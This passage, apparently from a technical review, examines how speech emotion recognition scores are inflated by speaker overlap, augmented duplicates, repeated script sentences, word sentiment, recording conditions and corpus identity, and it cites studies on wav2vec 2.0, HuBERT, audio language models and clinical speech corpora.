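| RAVDESS | 42.5 points | 16.6 points |
| Emo-DB | 35.6 points | 11.4 points |
| SAVEE | 59.2 points | 26.3 points |

On each corpus, every augmented configuration lost more than every unaugmented one. Across the three corpora, the augmented configurations lost 29.2 to 63.1 points and the others 6.9 to 31.4. But the models also differ in design. All four augmented models learned convolutional features from scratch, and three of them are variants of one network, so they are not four independent cases. The unaugmented group includes the only pretrained model, as well as the spectrogram transformer, which scored only 52% to 62% even in the leaked condition, so its score had less room to fall.

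The audit does not include a run that splits the original clips at random and then augments only the training portion. Such a run would separate the two effects, because speakers would still overlap but no test clip would have an altered copy in the training data.

The EARS result, which Baah-Mensah and Owusu offer as proof that the collapse is not limited to small corpora, may owe even more to duplicates. Their version of EARS has 749 clips, exactly seven for each of its 107 speakers, and seven emotions. If each speaker recorded each emotion once, then for an angry test clip, the training set could not contain a different angry recording by the same person. The model could still learn the person's usual voice from their other six clips, but its only example of that person sounding angry would be an altered copy of the test clip. Much of the 31-point drop could then come from removing those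 copies.

The speaker-independent models also had fewer people to learn from. After Baah-Mensah and Owusu set aside speakers for testing and validation, 19 of 24 remained for training on RAVDESS and 8 of 10 on Emo-DB. They report three training speakers for SAVEE, but their protocol leaves two of the four. A model that has heard only two men may fail on a third, even if it has memorised nothing about either, because two voices are too few to show how anger varies between people. Performance dropped most on SAVEE in all seven configurations.

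The number of training speakers cannot be the whole explanation, since all seven also lost more on RAVDESS than on Emo-DB. The losses on RAVDESS may be larger because a random split often puts one take of a performance in the training data and the other in the test data, so the two sets share near-duplicates even without augmentation.

The test actors speak the same sentences as the training actors, so even the speaker-independent scores may overestimate performance on ordinary speech.

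The frozen wav2vec 2.0 model held up best, and Baah-Mensah and Owusu tentatively suggest that its pretraining may have removed speaker information. However, probes of such models suggest that they retain it. Stafylakis and colleagues used frozen HuBERT features to identify the right speaker out of 1,251 for 89% to 96% of recordings, depending on how they summarised the features over time. In the depression study by Yeh and colleagues, a classifier on frozen wav2vec 2.0 features identified the right speaker out of 38 for 96% of test segments.

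So the features encode the speaker, even though the score on Emo-DB depends little on whether the test speakers also appear in the training data. The small classifier may have lacked the capacity to memorise each actor's performances, or the features may have separated the emotions so well that memorising added little.

### A comparison with equal amounts of training data

Yeh and colleagues avoided two of the audit's problems by keeping the test set and the number of training items fixed. They used clinical interviews with 189 people, 56 of whom met the study's questionnaire threshold for depression. They cut the interviews into 6,545 segments, set aside the 1,428 segments from 38 people, and divided each of these people's segments equally between two sets. One set (714 segments) was the test set in every experiment.

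They then built two training sets of 5,117 segments each. The first came entirely from the other 151 people. For the second, they replaced 714 of those segments with the unused half of the test speakers' segments. The two sets were therefore the same size, but only the second included speech from the people in the test.

The team also trained an adversarial version of each model, in which a second classifier learns to identify the speaker from the model's internal features. A gradient reversal layer reverses the gradient from this classifier before it reaches the feature extractor, which trains the extractor to produce features that make speakers harder to tell apart. The table gives the accuracy for depression in per cent. XLS-R is a multilingual model based on wav2vec 2.0.

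| Model | Encoder | Ordinary, new speakers | Ordinary, familiar speakers | Adversarial, new speakers | Adversarial, familiar speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, last layer | frozen | 54.1 | 76.8 | 57.6 | 75.9 |
| wav2vec 2.0, last layer | fine-tuned | 58.7 | 97.7 | 62.4 | 94.8 |
| wav2vec 2.0, all layers | frozen | 64.5 | 76.3 | 55.9 | 79.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0, all layers | fine-tuned | 70.3 | 98.3 | 66.6 | 96.5 |
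| XLS-R with eGeMAPS | frozen | 57.3 | 62.3 | 59.4 | 67.1 |
| XLS-R with eGeMAPS | fine-tuned | 58.7 | 67.0 | 54.8 | 54.8 |

The fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 model that uses the last layer has the widest gap, and its score on new speakers is weaker than it looks. The adversarial version of the fine-tuned XLS-R model has the same accuracy (54.76%) and F1 in both conditions, as a model would if it gave every segment the same label. If it did that, 54.76% of the test segments belong to one class, and the wav2vec 2.0 model did only four points better on new speakers than always choosing that class would.

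Adversarial training did not close the gap between familiar and new speakers. In the same wav2vec 2.0 model, it cut speaker identification accuracy from 91% to 67%, but chance is below 3%, so much speaker information remained. Emotion recognition accuracy stayed at 94.8% on familiar speakers and rose by nearly four points on new ones, but the two models that use all wav2vec 2.0 layers got worse on new speakers.

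This design shows clearly that the score depends on speaker overlap, but it can't isolate the effect of the voice. Each person gave a single interview, so the two halves of a person's speech also share a microphone, a room and a conversation, any of which the model could have recognised.

The result does not carry over directly to emotion, because each participant has one fixed label, whereas in a balanced acted corpus a model has to learn how each actor sounds in each emotion before familiarity with the actor helps. So there is no reason to expect a 39-point gap in SER. The design would transfer easily, though, and using it in the audit would have removed the difference in training size.

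### Overlap in IEMOCAP and in podcasts

IEMOCAP is less balanced than the corpora in the audit. In *An empirical analysis of information encoded in disentangled neural speaker representations*, Peri, Li and colleagues (2020) applied a chi-squared test to 1,403 of its clips and found that speaker and emotion are statistically dependent (p well below 0.001). The speaker's identity therefore provides some information about the emotion label, although the test does not measure how much.

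Several teams have run the same model on IEMOCAP with both random and speaker-independent splits. Wang, Boumadane and Heba (2021) made the most comparisons, in *A Fine-tuned Wav2vec 2.0/HuBERT Benchmark For Speech Emotion Recognition*. They fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT in 14 configurations to recognise four emotions. They averaged five runs for the random split and tested on one speaker at a time for the speaker-independent split. Accuracy was lower on unseen speakers in all 14 configurations, by 4.8 to 9.4 percentage points and by about 6.5 on average. The accuracy of their best model, a large HuBERT, fell from 79.6% to 73.0%.

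Gat, Aronowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Speaker Normalization for Self-supervised Speech Emotion Recognition*, got a similar result for the large HuBERT (78.3% and 71.9%) but a smaller gap for the base version (71.2% and 68.9%). In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the two versions dropped by almost the same amount, so it is unclear whether larger models rely more on speaker identity.

These gaps are much smaller than most of those in the audit. They come from pretrained models and a corpus with hundreds of usable clips per speaker, and neither team describes adding altered copies of clips. The gaps can't be attributed to speaker overlap alone, because a random split of IEMOCAP also spreads neighbouring turns of one conversation across training and test data. A model could therefore benefit from the shared recording session or the mood of the scene.

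A change in the labels can be mistaken for an effect of the split. One network in the review by Antoniou and colleagues had a published accuracy of 73.7% with a random split, but reached only 63.8% when they retrained it with a speaker-independent split. However, the original experiment had left out the clips labelled "happy" and kept the "excited" ones, while the new run merged the two labels. Antoniou and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the happy clips, but the 10-point drop cannot be divided between the change of split and the change of labels.

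For emotion ratings rather than categories, *audEERING's approach to the One-Minute-Gradual Emotion Challenge* (2018) reports a concordance correlation for valence of 0.401 when speakers were shuffled at random and 0.360 when they were kept separate.

Tran, Yin and Soleymani (2023), in *Personalized Adaptation with Pre-trained Speech Encoders for Continuous Emotion Recognition*, tested how the effect of speaker overlap changes with the number of training speakers. They took 50 test speakers from MSP-Podcast and set aside 200 seconds of speech from each as possible training data. They fine-tuned HuBERT to predict valence, using 50, 100, 250, 500 or 987 training speakers. For each number, they trained a second model in which the 50 test speakers replaced 50 of the original training speakers. They tested both models on the same recordings, so the overlap varied while the number of training speakers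 and the test set stayed the same.

Including test speakers in the training data helped less as the number of training speakers grew, and helped only marginally with the full training set. Tran and colleagues infer that a large, varied training set covers most ways of expressing emotion.

Part of the shrinkage follows from the design, since the test speakers made up all of the speakers in the smallest training set and only 5% in the largest. But every training set included their recordings, which added little once there were hundreds of other speakers. This is good evidence that speaker overlap matters much less on a corpus like MSP-Podcast than on one with four or ten actors.

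### When the system knows the speaker

Adapting to a particular speaker is a sensible goal for applications that have the same user every day. Shi, Li and Toda (2025), in *Speaker-Aware Multi-Task Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition*, treat speaker-dependent recognition as a task in its own right and build a model for it. *Audio2Face-3D* (2025) describes software that animates a digital face from speech and can tune its emotion recogniser to a user in two ways. The user can record one to three labelled clips per emotion, which the software uses to briefly retrain the recogniser, or supply one neutral clip, which the software places before each new recording as a reference. The labelled clips work better but take more effort.

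Ihori, Yamane and colleagues (2025), in *Few-shot Personalization via In-Context Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition*, measured the benefit on a larger scale than older corpora allow. They recorded 800 Japanese speakers, who each performed 50 utterances in each of seven emotions, with texts unrelated to the emotion. They trained an audio language model on 643 of these speakers and tested it on 79 others. At test time, the model received a few labelled clips from the new speaker along with the clip to classify, and its parameters did not change.

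Accuracy, averaged over speakers, was 66.4% with no examples, 69.8% with one and 75.7% with seven (one for each emotion). It still reached 72.7% when Ihori and colleagues chose six examples at random from emotions other than the test clip's, so the model was not simply matching the clip to an example of the same emotion. Up to four neutral examples raised accuracy only to about 70%, so examples help most when they show how the person's voice changes between emotions.

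Even after training on 643 people, the model's accuracy varied widely across new speakers. Without examples, it correctly classified 37% of one person's clips and 90% of another's. With seven examples, the lowest accuracy rose to 47%.

Tran and colleagues adapted a model to speakers without using labels from them. They continued HuBERT's pretraining on the podcast recordings, including unlabelled test recordings, and gave the model a learned vector for each speaker. They also looked for training speakers whose voices were similar to a test speaker's, then stretched or compressed the test speaker's predicted ratings to match the spread of those speakers' ratings. Together, these steps raised the average per-speaker concordance correlation for valence from 0.514 to 0.578. On 62 speakers who were new to the adapted model, it rose from 0.290 to 0.332.

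Adjusting the spread comes close to a shortcut, since it uses who a person sounds like to predict how their ratings vary. But it gave a small improvement even for people the model had never heard, which the model could not have achieved by memorising links between particular speakers and their labels.

A split with overlapping speakers can therefore be the right test for a product that will already have recordings of its users, as long as the test recordings are new rather than altered copies and the task requires more than remembering each speaker's label. Yeh and colleagues compare their overlapping condition to a clinic that already has recordings of a returning patient. In their data nobody's diagnosis changes, so a model can score almost perfectly by recognising the patient and repeating the old label. In a real clinic, such a model would keep repeating that label after the patient had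 recovered.

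## Words and scripts that give the emotion away

A speaker-independent split puts different speakers in the training and test sets, but both sets may still contain the same sentences. If each sentence is paired with one emotion, a model can learn these pairings and score well on new speakers.

### How wording comes to predict the label

How well the wording predicts the emotion depends on how the corpus makers chose the sentences. A classifier given only the sentence does best by always predicting that sentence's most frequent emotion. In RAVDESS, every actor says both sentences in every emotion, so the sentence does not help predict the emotion.

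The Japanese corpus JTES is at the other extreme. Atmaja and Sasou (2022), in *Effect of different splitting criteria on the performance of speech emotion recognition*, describe how 100 speakers read 200 sentences adapted from Twitter posts, 50 each for joy, anger, sadness and neutral. Each sentence has only one label, so knowing the sentence is enough to get every label right. SAVEE lies in between. Its speakers read 15 sentences per emotion, and only three of these are the same in every emotion, according to Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*

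A model can predict the emotion label from a sentence's words either because it was trained on that exact sentence or because the meaning suggests the emotion. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) reports results for both on eNTERFACE'05, an acted corpus in which each sentence was written to express one of six emotions. A simple classifier trained on the transcripts reached a macro-F1 of 1.00 because the corpus repeats the same few sentences. OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5, which was not trained on the corpus for this test, named the right emotion for 82% of the transcripts, so most of the sentences also reveal the emotion by their meaning.

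The same kind of classifier reached a macro-F1 of only 0.27 on the television dialogue of MELD and 0.24 on CMU-MOSEI, a collection of opinion videos. Few lines recur in either dataset, so the classifier had to rely on their meaning, which provided little information about the emotion.

Words can reveal the emotion label even when speech is improvised. In the IEMOCAP scene about lost luggage, the passenger is supposed to be furious, so a passenger's turn that mentions a suitcase is likely to be angry, although the word has nothing to do with anger outside that scene.

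### Testing on new sentences

Meyer, Buschermöhle and Fingscheidt (2018), in *What Do Classifiers Actually Learn?*, reported that a minor change to how a popular speech emotion recognition database was split cut accuracy by about 55 percentage points. They concluded that the classifier had learned linguistic content instead of emotion. More than half of the original score must have depended on something that the training and test sets shared under the first split.

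Atmaja and Sasou varied speakers and sentences separately on JTES. Their model's input was 6,552 statistics per clip, summarising measurements such as energy, pitch and the spectrum, with no transcript. The classifier was a small network with three hidden layers. In the fairest of their three experiments, every version had 14,400 training clips and 400 test clips.

| Test clips | Accuracy |
|---|---|
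| Familiar speakers, familiar sentences | 89.4% |
| New speakers, familiar sentences | 86.6% |
| Familiar speakers, new sentences | 62.4% |
| New speakers, new sentences | 70.7% |

The model's score fell by less than 3 points on new speakers but by 27 on new sentences. A model can evidently recognise a sentence without recognising any words, because the spectral measurements reflect the speech sounds as well as the speaker's tone.

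Oddly, the model scored lower on new sentences from familiar speakers than on new sentences from new speakers. Atmaja and Sasou suggest that the model learns more under the stricter split, but the choice of test sentences may explain the difference. The 400 clips in the third row contain one sentence per emotion, read by all 100 speakers, so a single unusual sentence could shift the score by many points. Judging by the sample sizes, the fourth row covers ten sentences per emotion, so 70.7% is the more reliable figure.

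Human listeners identified the emotion in 75.5% of JTES recordings. The usual speaker-independent test would put this small network 11 points ahead of people, but the test with new sentences puts it 5 points behind.

Memorised sentences may not account for the whole drop. New sentences also contain new sequences of speech sounds, which affect the same spectral measurements as emotion does, so accuracy might fall somewhat even in a corpus where the sentence doesn't predict the label. Running the same comparison on CREMA-D, where the actors say the same 12 sentences in different emotions, would help show how large this effect is.

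*Beyond the Labels* (Pešán, Kesiraju and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem in a corpus for recognising cognitive load, or how hard a speaker is having to think. Participants memorised letters while judging whether sentences from a closed set made sense. The researchers identified 81 of these sentences and predicted the load level for each from its most common level in the training data. This lookup had a UAR of 0.57 on the original test split, where chance is 0.33. When they split the corpus again so that no sentence appeared in both the training and test data, the UAR necessarily fell to 0.33, because the lookup has no information about sentences missing from the training data.

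They ran two speech systems on both splits. One used i-vectors, an older way of summarising a recording as a short list of numbers, and its score fell from 0.64 to 0.51. The other used HuBERT features, and its score fell from 0.74 to 0.52. Both stayed well above chance, so they had learned something other than the sentences. But HuBERT's lead shrank from 0.10 to 0.01, which suggests that most of it came from recognising sentences better.

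The new split put the same speakers in training and test data. Pešán and colleagues argue that this does not matter because every speaker went through every load level. A model could still learn how a particular person sounds under each load, as with the invented actors A and B. If so, the new scores are slightly too high, and the true drop in performance from losing the sentences is larger than the measured one.

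### Similar scores on IEMOCAP

Pešán and colleagues also tried two predictors on IEMOCAP that don't use the sound of the voice. The first gave every clip the most common emotion of its scene (a play or an improvised scenario), without using the words spoken in the clip, and had a UAR of 0.62 on four emotions, where chance is 0.25. The second, a simple classifier trained on transcripts, reached 0.61 with either human or automatic transcripts. For comparison, they quote results from earlier papers: 0.67 for wav2vec 2.0, 0.68 for HuBERT and 0.71 for a system that combines several kinds of acoustic feature.

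These figures show that the scene and the words are available as cues, and that either could support most of a typical score, but not that the speech systems used them. Suppose that a transcript classifier gets 61 of 100 clips right and a speech classifier gets 67. With those totals, the number of clips that both get right could be anywhere from 28 to 61. If it were 28, the two classifiers would be succeeding largely on different clips, probably for different reasons.

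Pepino, Riera and colleagues (2024), in *Fusion approaches for emotion recognition from speech using acoustic and text-based features*, provide evidence that an audio model can recognize emotion without relying on repeated script lines. They trained one small network on IEMOCAP transcripts and another on acoustic features such as pitch and loudness. When they kept only the test speakers out of the training data, the transcript network scored much better than when they also kept out the play used for testing. The acoustic network scored about the same either way, although the repeated lines were available to it too.

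The acoustic network on JTES did depend on familiar sentences. The results may differ because JTES has 100 readings of every sentence, all with the same label, while IEMOCAP has only a few performances of each scripted line.

When the training and test data shared no speakers or plays, the two IEMOCAP networks had nearly equal average recall, 56.0% for audio and 55.2% for text. A network that combined them reached 65.1%. If the acoustic network had been relying on the words, adding them should have helped very little.

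Despite this result, systems built on wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT may rely on the words, because those models learn far more about speech sounds and words during pretraining than a small network can learn from pitch and loudness. The clearest evidence that they do comes from predictions of valence.

### Valence and the sentiment of the words

For years, models predicted arousal from speech much better than valence. A loud, fast voice suggests high arousal, but the speaker may be joyful or furious. In *Dawn of the transformer era in speech emotion recognition* (2023), Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues largely closed this gap by fine-tuning pretrained models on MSP-Podcast. *Usefulness of Emotional Prosody in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) reports their concordance correlations as 0.744 for arousal, 0.655 for dominance and 0.638 for valence. An earlier leading system had reached only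 0.377 for valence.

Wagner and colleagues attributed the improvement to words that the models had implicitly learned to recognise. One reason was that adding features from a text model did not improve valence predictions for their two best speech models, which suggests that these models already captured the information. The text features did help models pretrained on many languages, which started with lower valence scores.

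In *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge*, Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2022) replaced the MSP-Podcast test recordings with synthetic speech that had the same words but a neutral voice. They transcribed the recordings automatically and had a speech synthesiser read out the transcripts. The fine-tuned model's concordance correlation for valence fell from about 0.63 on the real recordings to 0.386. For arousal it fell from 0.745 to 0.041, and for dominance it also fell nearly to zero.

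So this model scored about as well on valence from the words alone as the earlier system had on real speech. The true figure may be higher, since the automatic transcripts had a word error rate of 35%. The synthesiser doesn't seem to have conveyed the emotion by reading sad sentences in a sad voice, because the model found almost no arousal in the synthetic speech. A second model, whose pretrained layers stayed frozen, had predicted arousal well from real voices but scored close to zero on all three dimensions with the synthetic ones.

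In real speech, words and voice often convey the same emotion, so a model that loses one can partly rely on the other. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that words supply 0.386 of the original 0.63 and the voice supplies the rest. Measuring how much of the score depends on the words would require the opposite test, which keeps the emotional voice and removes the meaning.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also synthesised short sentences about air travel, such as "That was a dreadful flight", and changed one word at a time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average predicted valence was 0.395 with a negative word, 0.565 with a neutral one and 0.692 with a positive one. Only the difference between negative and neutral was statistically significant. Words such as "really" and "somewhat" made little difference.

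The model applied a cruder rule to negation. Adding "not" to neutral sentences lowered predicted valence from 0.565 to 0.450. Adding it to negative sentences should have raised valence, since "not dreadful" is better than "dreadful", but the average fell slightly, from 0.395 to 0.372 (not a significant difference).

All three claims about a cue have some support in the case of negation. The cue was available in the training data, where clips with more negations had slightly lower valence ratings (a correlation of −0.14). Fine-tuning strengthened the encoding, since a probe recovered the number of negations much more accurately from the fine-tuned model's features than from the frozen model's. On real test clips, the model tended to predict too low a valence when there were more negations, which suggests that the rule reduces its accuracy. This correlation is small (0.13), so the loss of accuracy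 is probably small too.

### Do better valence models depend more on words?

Derington and colleagues ran the synthetic-speech test on all seven pretrained models of Wagner and colleagues, and on CNN14, a convolutional network without pretraining. The table shows how much each model's average predicted valence changed when the neutrally spoken English words were negative or positive, and its average concordance correlation for valence on real speech.

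| Model | Negative words | Positive words | Valence score on real speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large, with telephone speech in pretraining | −0.12 | +0.13 | 0.50 |
| HuBERT large | −0.12 | +0.12 | 0.49 |
| HuBERT base | −0.09 | +0.11 | 0.40 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | −0.03 | +0.05 | 0.37 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, 23 languages | −0.02 | +0.02 | 0.36 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, English audiobooks | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
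| XLS-R, 128 languages | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| CNN14 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

The models that react most to the words also predict valence best, but all seven pretrained models score similarly on arousal, between 0.60 and 0.64. This fits the idea that the words account for much of the differences in valence scores. However, the models also differ in their pretraining data and methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the words.

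Pretraining also seems to help in other ways. Two pretrained models at the bottom of the table barely reacted to sentiment but still scored 0.30 and 0.32, well above CNN14. They may have learned to get more valence information from the voice itself.

Derington and colleagues include this experiment in a larger suite of pass-or-fail tests, but use it to test fairness between languages. The test measures how far positive or negative wording shifts a model's predictions in each of eight languages, and the model fails if the shift in one language differs too much from the average. A model that relies on the words equally in every language would therefore pass. The size of the shifts is a better indication of whether a model ignores the words.

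Wording also affected emotion categories. Four of the pretrained models predicted "happiness" more often and "sadness" less often for positive English sentences, even though the synthetic voice was neutral. For two of these models, sentiment also shifted arousal and dominance in the same direction, so wording can affect more than valence.

### Audio language models with conflicting cues

Audio language models have an obvious reason to favour the words, since the language model inside them has usually learned from a huge amount of text first. Chen and colleagues designed the LISTEN benchmark, published in October 2025, to test this. It contains 7,939 multiple-choice questions in four conditions:

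- Neutral wording with an emotional voice, from acted corpora such as CREMA-D and RAVDESS.
- Wording and voice that match, from corpora such as IEMOCAP and MSP-Podcast.
- Wording and voice that conflict, from sarcastic lines in television programmes.
- Sounds without words, such as laughs and sighs from IEMOCAP.

They tested five models that accept audio: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni and Baichuan-Omni-1.5. The table shows the lowest and highest percentage accuracy among the five, along with the score for always choosing the most common label.

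| Condition | Commonest label | Audio only | Audio and transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 16.9 | 16.5–34.9 | 15.2–41.7 |
| Matching wording | 26.5 | 30.7–42.4 | 36.0–43.1 |
| Conflicting wording | 39.0 | 35.8–38.5 | 36.0–42.6 |
| No words | 32.6 | 15.7–22.7 | not tested |

Chen and colleagues add a second baseline, which accounts for a model's tendency to favour certain answers. If a model gives answer i in a share pᵢ of cases, and i is correct in a share qᵢ, then giving the same mix of answers at random has an expected accuracy of Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ. With neutral wording and audio alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 34.9% against a baseline of 12.8%, so it was getting information from the voice. On laughs and sighs, the best score was 22.7% against a baseline of about 11%, which is better than random but worse than always choosing the most common label.

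Chen and colleagues conclude that the models mostly transcribe instead of listening. The scores alone cannot establish that, because a model would do poorly in the first condition whether it followed the neutral words or was bad at recognizing emotion in a voice. Human listeners also often missed the intended emotion in CREMA-D.

Adding a neutral transcript to the same audio provides better evidence. The transcript adds no information about the emotion, yet Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 34.0% to 19.8%, so the written words clearly influenced its answers. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 34.9% to 41.7%, so the conclusion does not fit all five models equally well.

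The results on sarcastic lines also suggest that the models make some use of the voice. Given only the transcript, Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly answered "happiness", "neutral", "surprise" or "sadness". With the recording, it answered "ridicule" or "frustration" for a large share of the clips. It apparently detected the sarcasm but could not identify the underlying emotion.

In June 2026, Jing and Laban tested a newer model, gpt-audio-1.5, giving it either the transcript alone or the transcript with the recording. On eNTERFACE'05, adding the recording raised accuracy from 84.7% to 87.3% with a simple prompt, and from 81.4% to 90.7% with a prompt that included rules for resolving conflicts between words and voice. On MELD, which consists of television dialogue, adding the recording lowered accuracy from 59.7% to 58.0% with the simple prompt and from 60.6% to 54.0% with the rules.

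A recording may influence a model's answers even when it doesn't improve accuracy. GLM-4-Voice, another model in the study, changed more than a third of its answers on eNTERFACE'05 when it received the audio, but it did not become more accurate.

Jing and Laban also scored the disagreement between each clip's wording and voice by comparing emotion ratings of the words with a speech model's ratings of the audio. When gpt-audio-1.5 was given the recording, a clip with one standard deviation more disagreement had 15% to 25% higher odds of a wrong answer, depending on the corpus. When it was given only the transcript, the direction of the effect differed between corpora. The score may miss some of the disagreement because the voice ratings came from a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on MSP-Podcast, and such models can take valence partly from the words.

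### When using the words is a shortcut

In ordinary conversation, words are good evidence of emotion. On four emotions in MSP-Podcast, where no script links the speakers' words to a label, Pepino and colleagues got an average recall of 51.0% from automatic transcripts, 45.7% from acoustic features and 59.1% from the best combination of the two. Wagner and colleagues treat the information about words that a model learns implicitly as an advantage, since one model can then use both words and acoustics without a separate speech recogniser.

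According to psychological research that Jing and Laban review, listeners cannot fully ignore the words either, although the voice often influences their judgement more. The people who rated MSP-Podcast heard what the speakers said, so their ratings probably partly reflect the wording. A model that judged tone of voice perfectly but ignored the words would lose accuracy when scored against such ratings.

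Relying on words is hardest to defend when someone presents a system as able to read tone of voice. Such a system should catch the anger of a customer who says "that's fine" through gritted teeth, but a model that follows the words will miss it. Pešán and colleagues therefore want evaluations that separate what people say from how they say it. Chen and colleagues warn that test clips with words like "furious" can make a model seem better at detecting emotion from the voice than it is.

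Both sides can be right because they have different tasks in mind. A system meant to recognise emotion from speech as a whole can legitimately use the meaning of the words, because meaning remains informative in new conversations. Memorising that a particular line or a lost suitcase goes with anger is still a shortcut, because the rule fails when people talk about something else. Such a system should therefore be tested on new sentences and scenarios as well as new speakers.

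To test a claim that a system recognises emotion from tone of voice, researchers need sentences whose wording is neutral or conflicts with the tone, not just new sentences, because the system could also use meaning as a shortcut. The same applies to a claim that a model trained on English recognises emotion in any language, because whatever it has learned from English words will be of little use in Japanese.

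## Recording conditions and corpus identity as cues

A test with new speakers and new sentences may still use the same microphone and room as the training data. These conditions can reveal the emotion label in two ways. A recording cue varies within one corpus. For example, if an engineer lowers the gain for angry clips so that shouting doesn't distort, a model can use the low gain to predict anger. A corpus cue appears when researchers pool corpora that contain different proportions of each emotion, because a model that recognises the corpus can predict the emotions that are more common in it.

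### Why a balanced pool can contain a corpus cue

Suppose a researcher pools two corpora of 1,000 clips each:

| | Neutral | Angry |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus A | 700 | 300 |
| Corpus B | 300 | 700 |
| Pool | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The pool is perfectly balanced, so always giving the same answer would be right half the time. But a classifier that labels every clip from A neutral and every clip from B angry gets 1,400 of the 2,000 right, an accuracy of 70%. It recognises 700 of the 1,000 clips of each emotion, so its UAR is also 70%. The formula for speakers applies here too, with the corpus c in place of the speaker:

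Σ_c P(c) × maxₑ P(e | c) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.7

Balancing the emotions within each corpus removes this cue. Keeping 300 clips of each emotion from each corpus means discarding 800 clips, but a model that guesses the emotion from the corpus alone is then right only half the time. A model could still learn a separate rule for each corpus, just as it could learn a separate pitch threshold for each actor. For instance, if corpus A is quieter than corpus B, the loudness that indicates anger may differ between them.

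Real corpora can differ more than A and B do. Neutral clips make up 58% of the second MSP-Podcast test set (counting only the eight main emotions) but only 7% of the spoken clips in RAVDESS. Corpora can also have different labels. Emo-DB includes boredom but CREMA-D does not, so a model trained on both could rule out boredom whenever it recognised a CREMA-D recording.

*Domain mismatch and data augmentation in speech emotion recognition* describes an experiment testing whether a model learns separate rules for each corpus. The researchers first altered recordings from MSP-Podcast and IEMOCAP to make the two corpora more alike in sound quality and reverberation. In IEMOCAP, they also swapped the labels "angry" and "happy", and "sad" and "neutral". They then trained the convolutional network CNN14 on both corpora together. If the network used the same vocal features to classify emotion in both,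 the contradictory labels should have lowered its scores, but the scores hardly changed.

The interpretation of this result depends on whether the IEMOCAP test clips also had swapped labels. If they did, the network must have learned opposite rules for the two corpora, which requires telling them apart. If they had their original labels, the IEMOCAP training labels must have had little effect on the network, which is plausible because MSP-Podcast is much larger. In *Exploring cross-dataset generalization of Speech Emotion Recognition models*, Emmanouilidou and Gamper (2025) mention their earlier finding that large pretrained models can form fragmented representations of a class, which fits the first explanation.

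### Emotions recorded one block at a time

Recording order can create a cue within a single corpus. *EmoTale* (Hjuler, Skat-Rørdam and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of 450 Danish and 350 English clips from 18 people. Each participant acted five sentences in five emotions (neutral, anger, sadness, happiness and boredom). Like the RAVDESS actors, they finished all the sentences in one emotion before starting the next. The team asked them to evoke each emotion by recalling a time they had felt it strongly.

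With this procedure, anything that changes slowly during a session can differ between emotions. For example, a participant's voice may tire, or the microphone they are wearing may slip. If every participant recorded the emotions in the same order, the same drift could affect the same emotions throughout the corpus, and testing on new speakers would not remove the cue. If the order varied, a rule such as "quieter means boredom" would usually fail on a new speaker. Hjuler and colleagues do not report the order, so it is unclear whether any such cue is the same for every speaker.

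There is some evidence that models trained on EmoTale do not rely mainly on drift. The best classifier reached a UAR of 64.1% on speakers left out of training, where chance is 20%. In a separate test with four emotions, classifiers trained on EmoTale scored higher on Emo-DB than on new EmoTale speakers. A rule based on drift in the Danish sessions would help little on German recordings made decades earlier, so the classifiers must have learned something that transfers. Drift could still have raised the EmoTale score itself. One way to check is to train a classifier on only the background noise in the clips.

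### Classifying the silence

*Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) applied this kind of test to clinical speech, using the silent parts of recordings from the Pitt corpus, a standard dataset of speech from people with and without Alzheimer's disease. A classifier trained on the silence alone was almost 100% accurate.

Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022) found a similar problem with dysarthria, a disorder of the muscle control needed for speaking. In the TORGO corpus, patients' recordings were noisier than those of healthy speakers, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of about −4 dB compared with 2 dB. The researchers trained seven kinds of classifier to distinguish patients from healthy speakers, using either the speech or the gaps between speech, and tested them on one speaker at a time. The best classifier labelled 100% of speakers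 correctly from the gaps and 71% from the speech, where chance was about 50%. Frozen wav2vec 2.0 features did little better than chance on either.

In *All I Hear is Noise?* (September 2026), Jouaiti and Ma extended the test to five clinical corpora. They used a voice detector to find the parts without speech, joined these, and trained a classifier on them. For comparison, they trained the same type of classifier on full recordings and on the first second of each recording. They put about 80% of the speakers in the training set and the rest in the test set.

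They report weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes in proportion to their size. This score can be high even for a classifier that always gives the same answer. If the larger class makes up a share p of the test items, always choosing it gives a recall of 1 and a precision of p for that class, and an F1 of zero for the other. The weighted F1 is then:

p × 2p / (1 + p) = 2p² / (1 + p)

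In the depression corpus, 209 of the 275 participants (76%) are not depressed, and always answering "not depressed" scores about 0.66. For TORGO, *Bridging ASR and LLMs for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025) reports 13.7 hours of typical speech and 7.3 hours of dysarthric speech. If the test recordings have the same proportions, always answering "healthy" scores about 0.52.

| Features | Depression, full recording | Depression, silence | Dysarthria, full recording | Dysarthria, silence |
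|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComParE (6,373 measurements) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| eGeMAPS (88 measurements) | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Always the larger class (estimate) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

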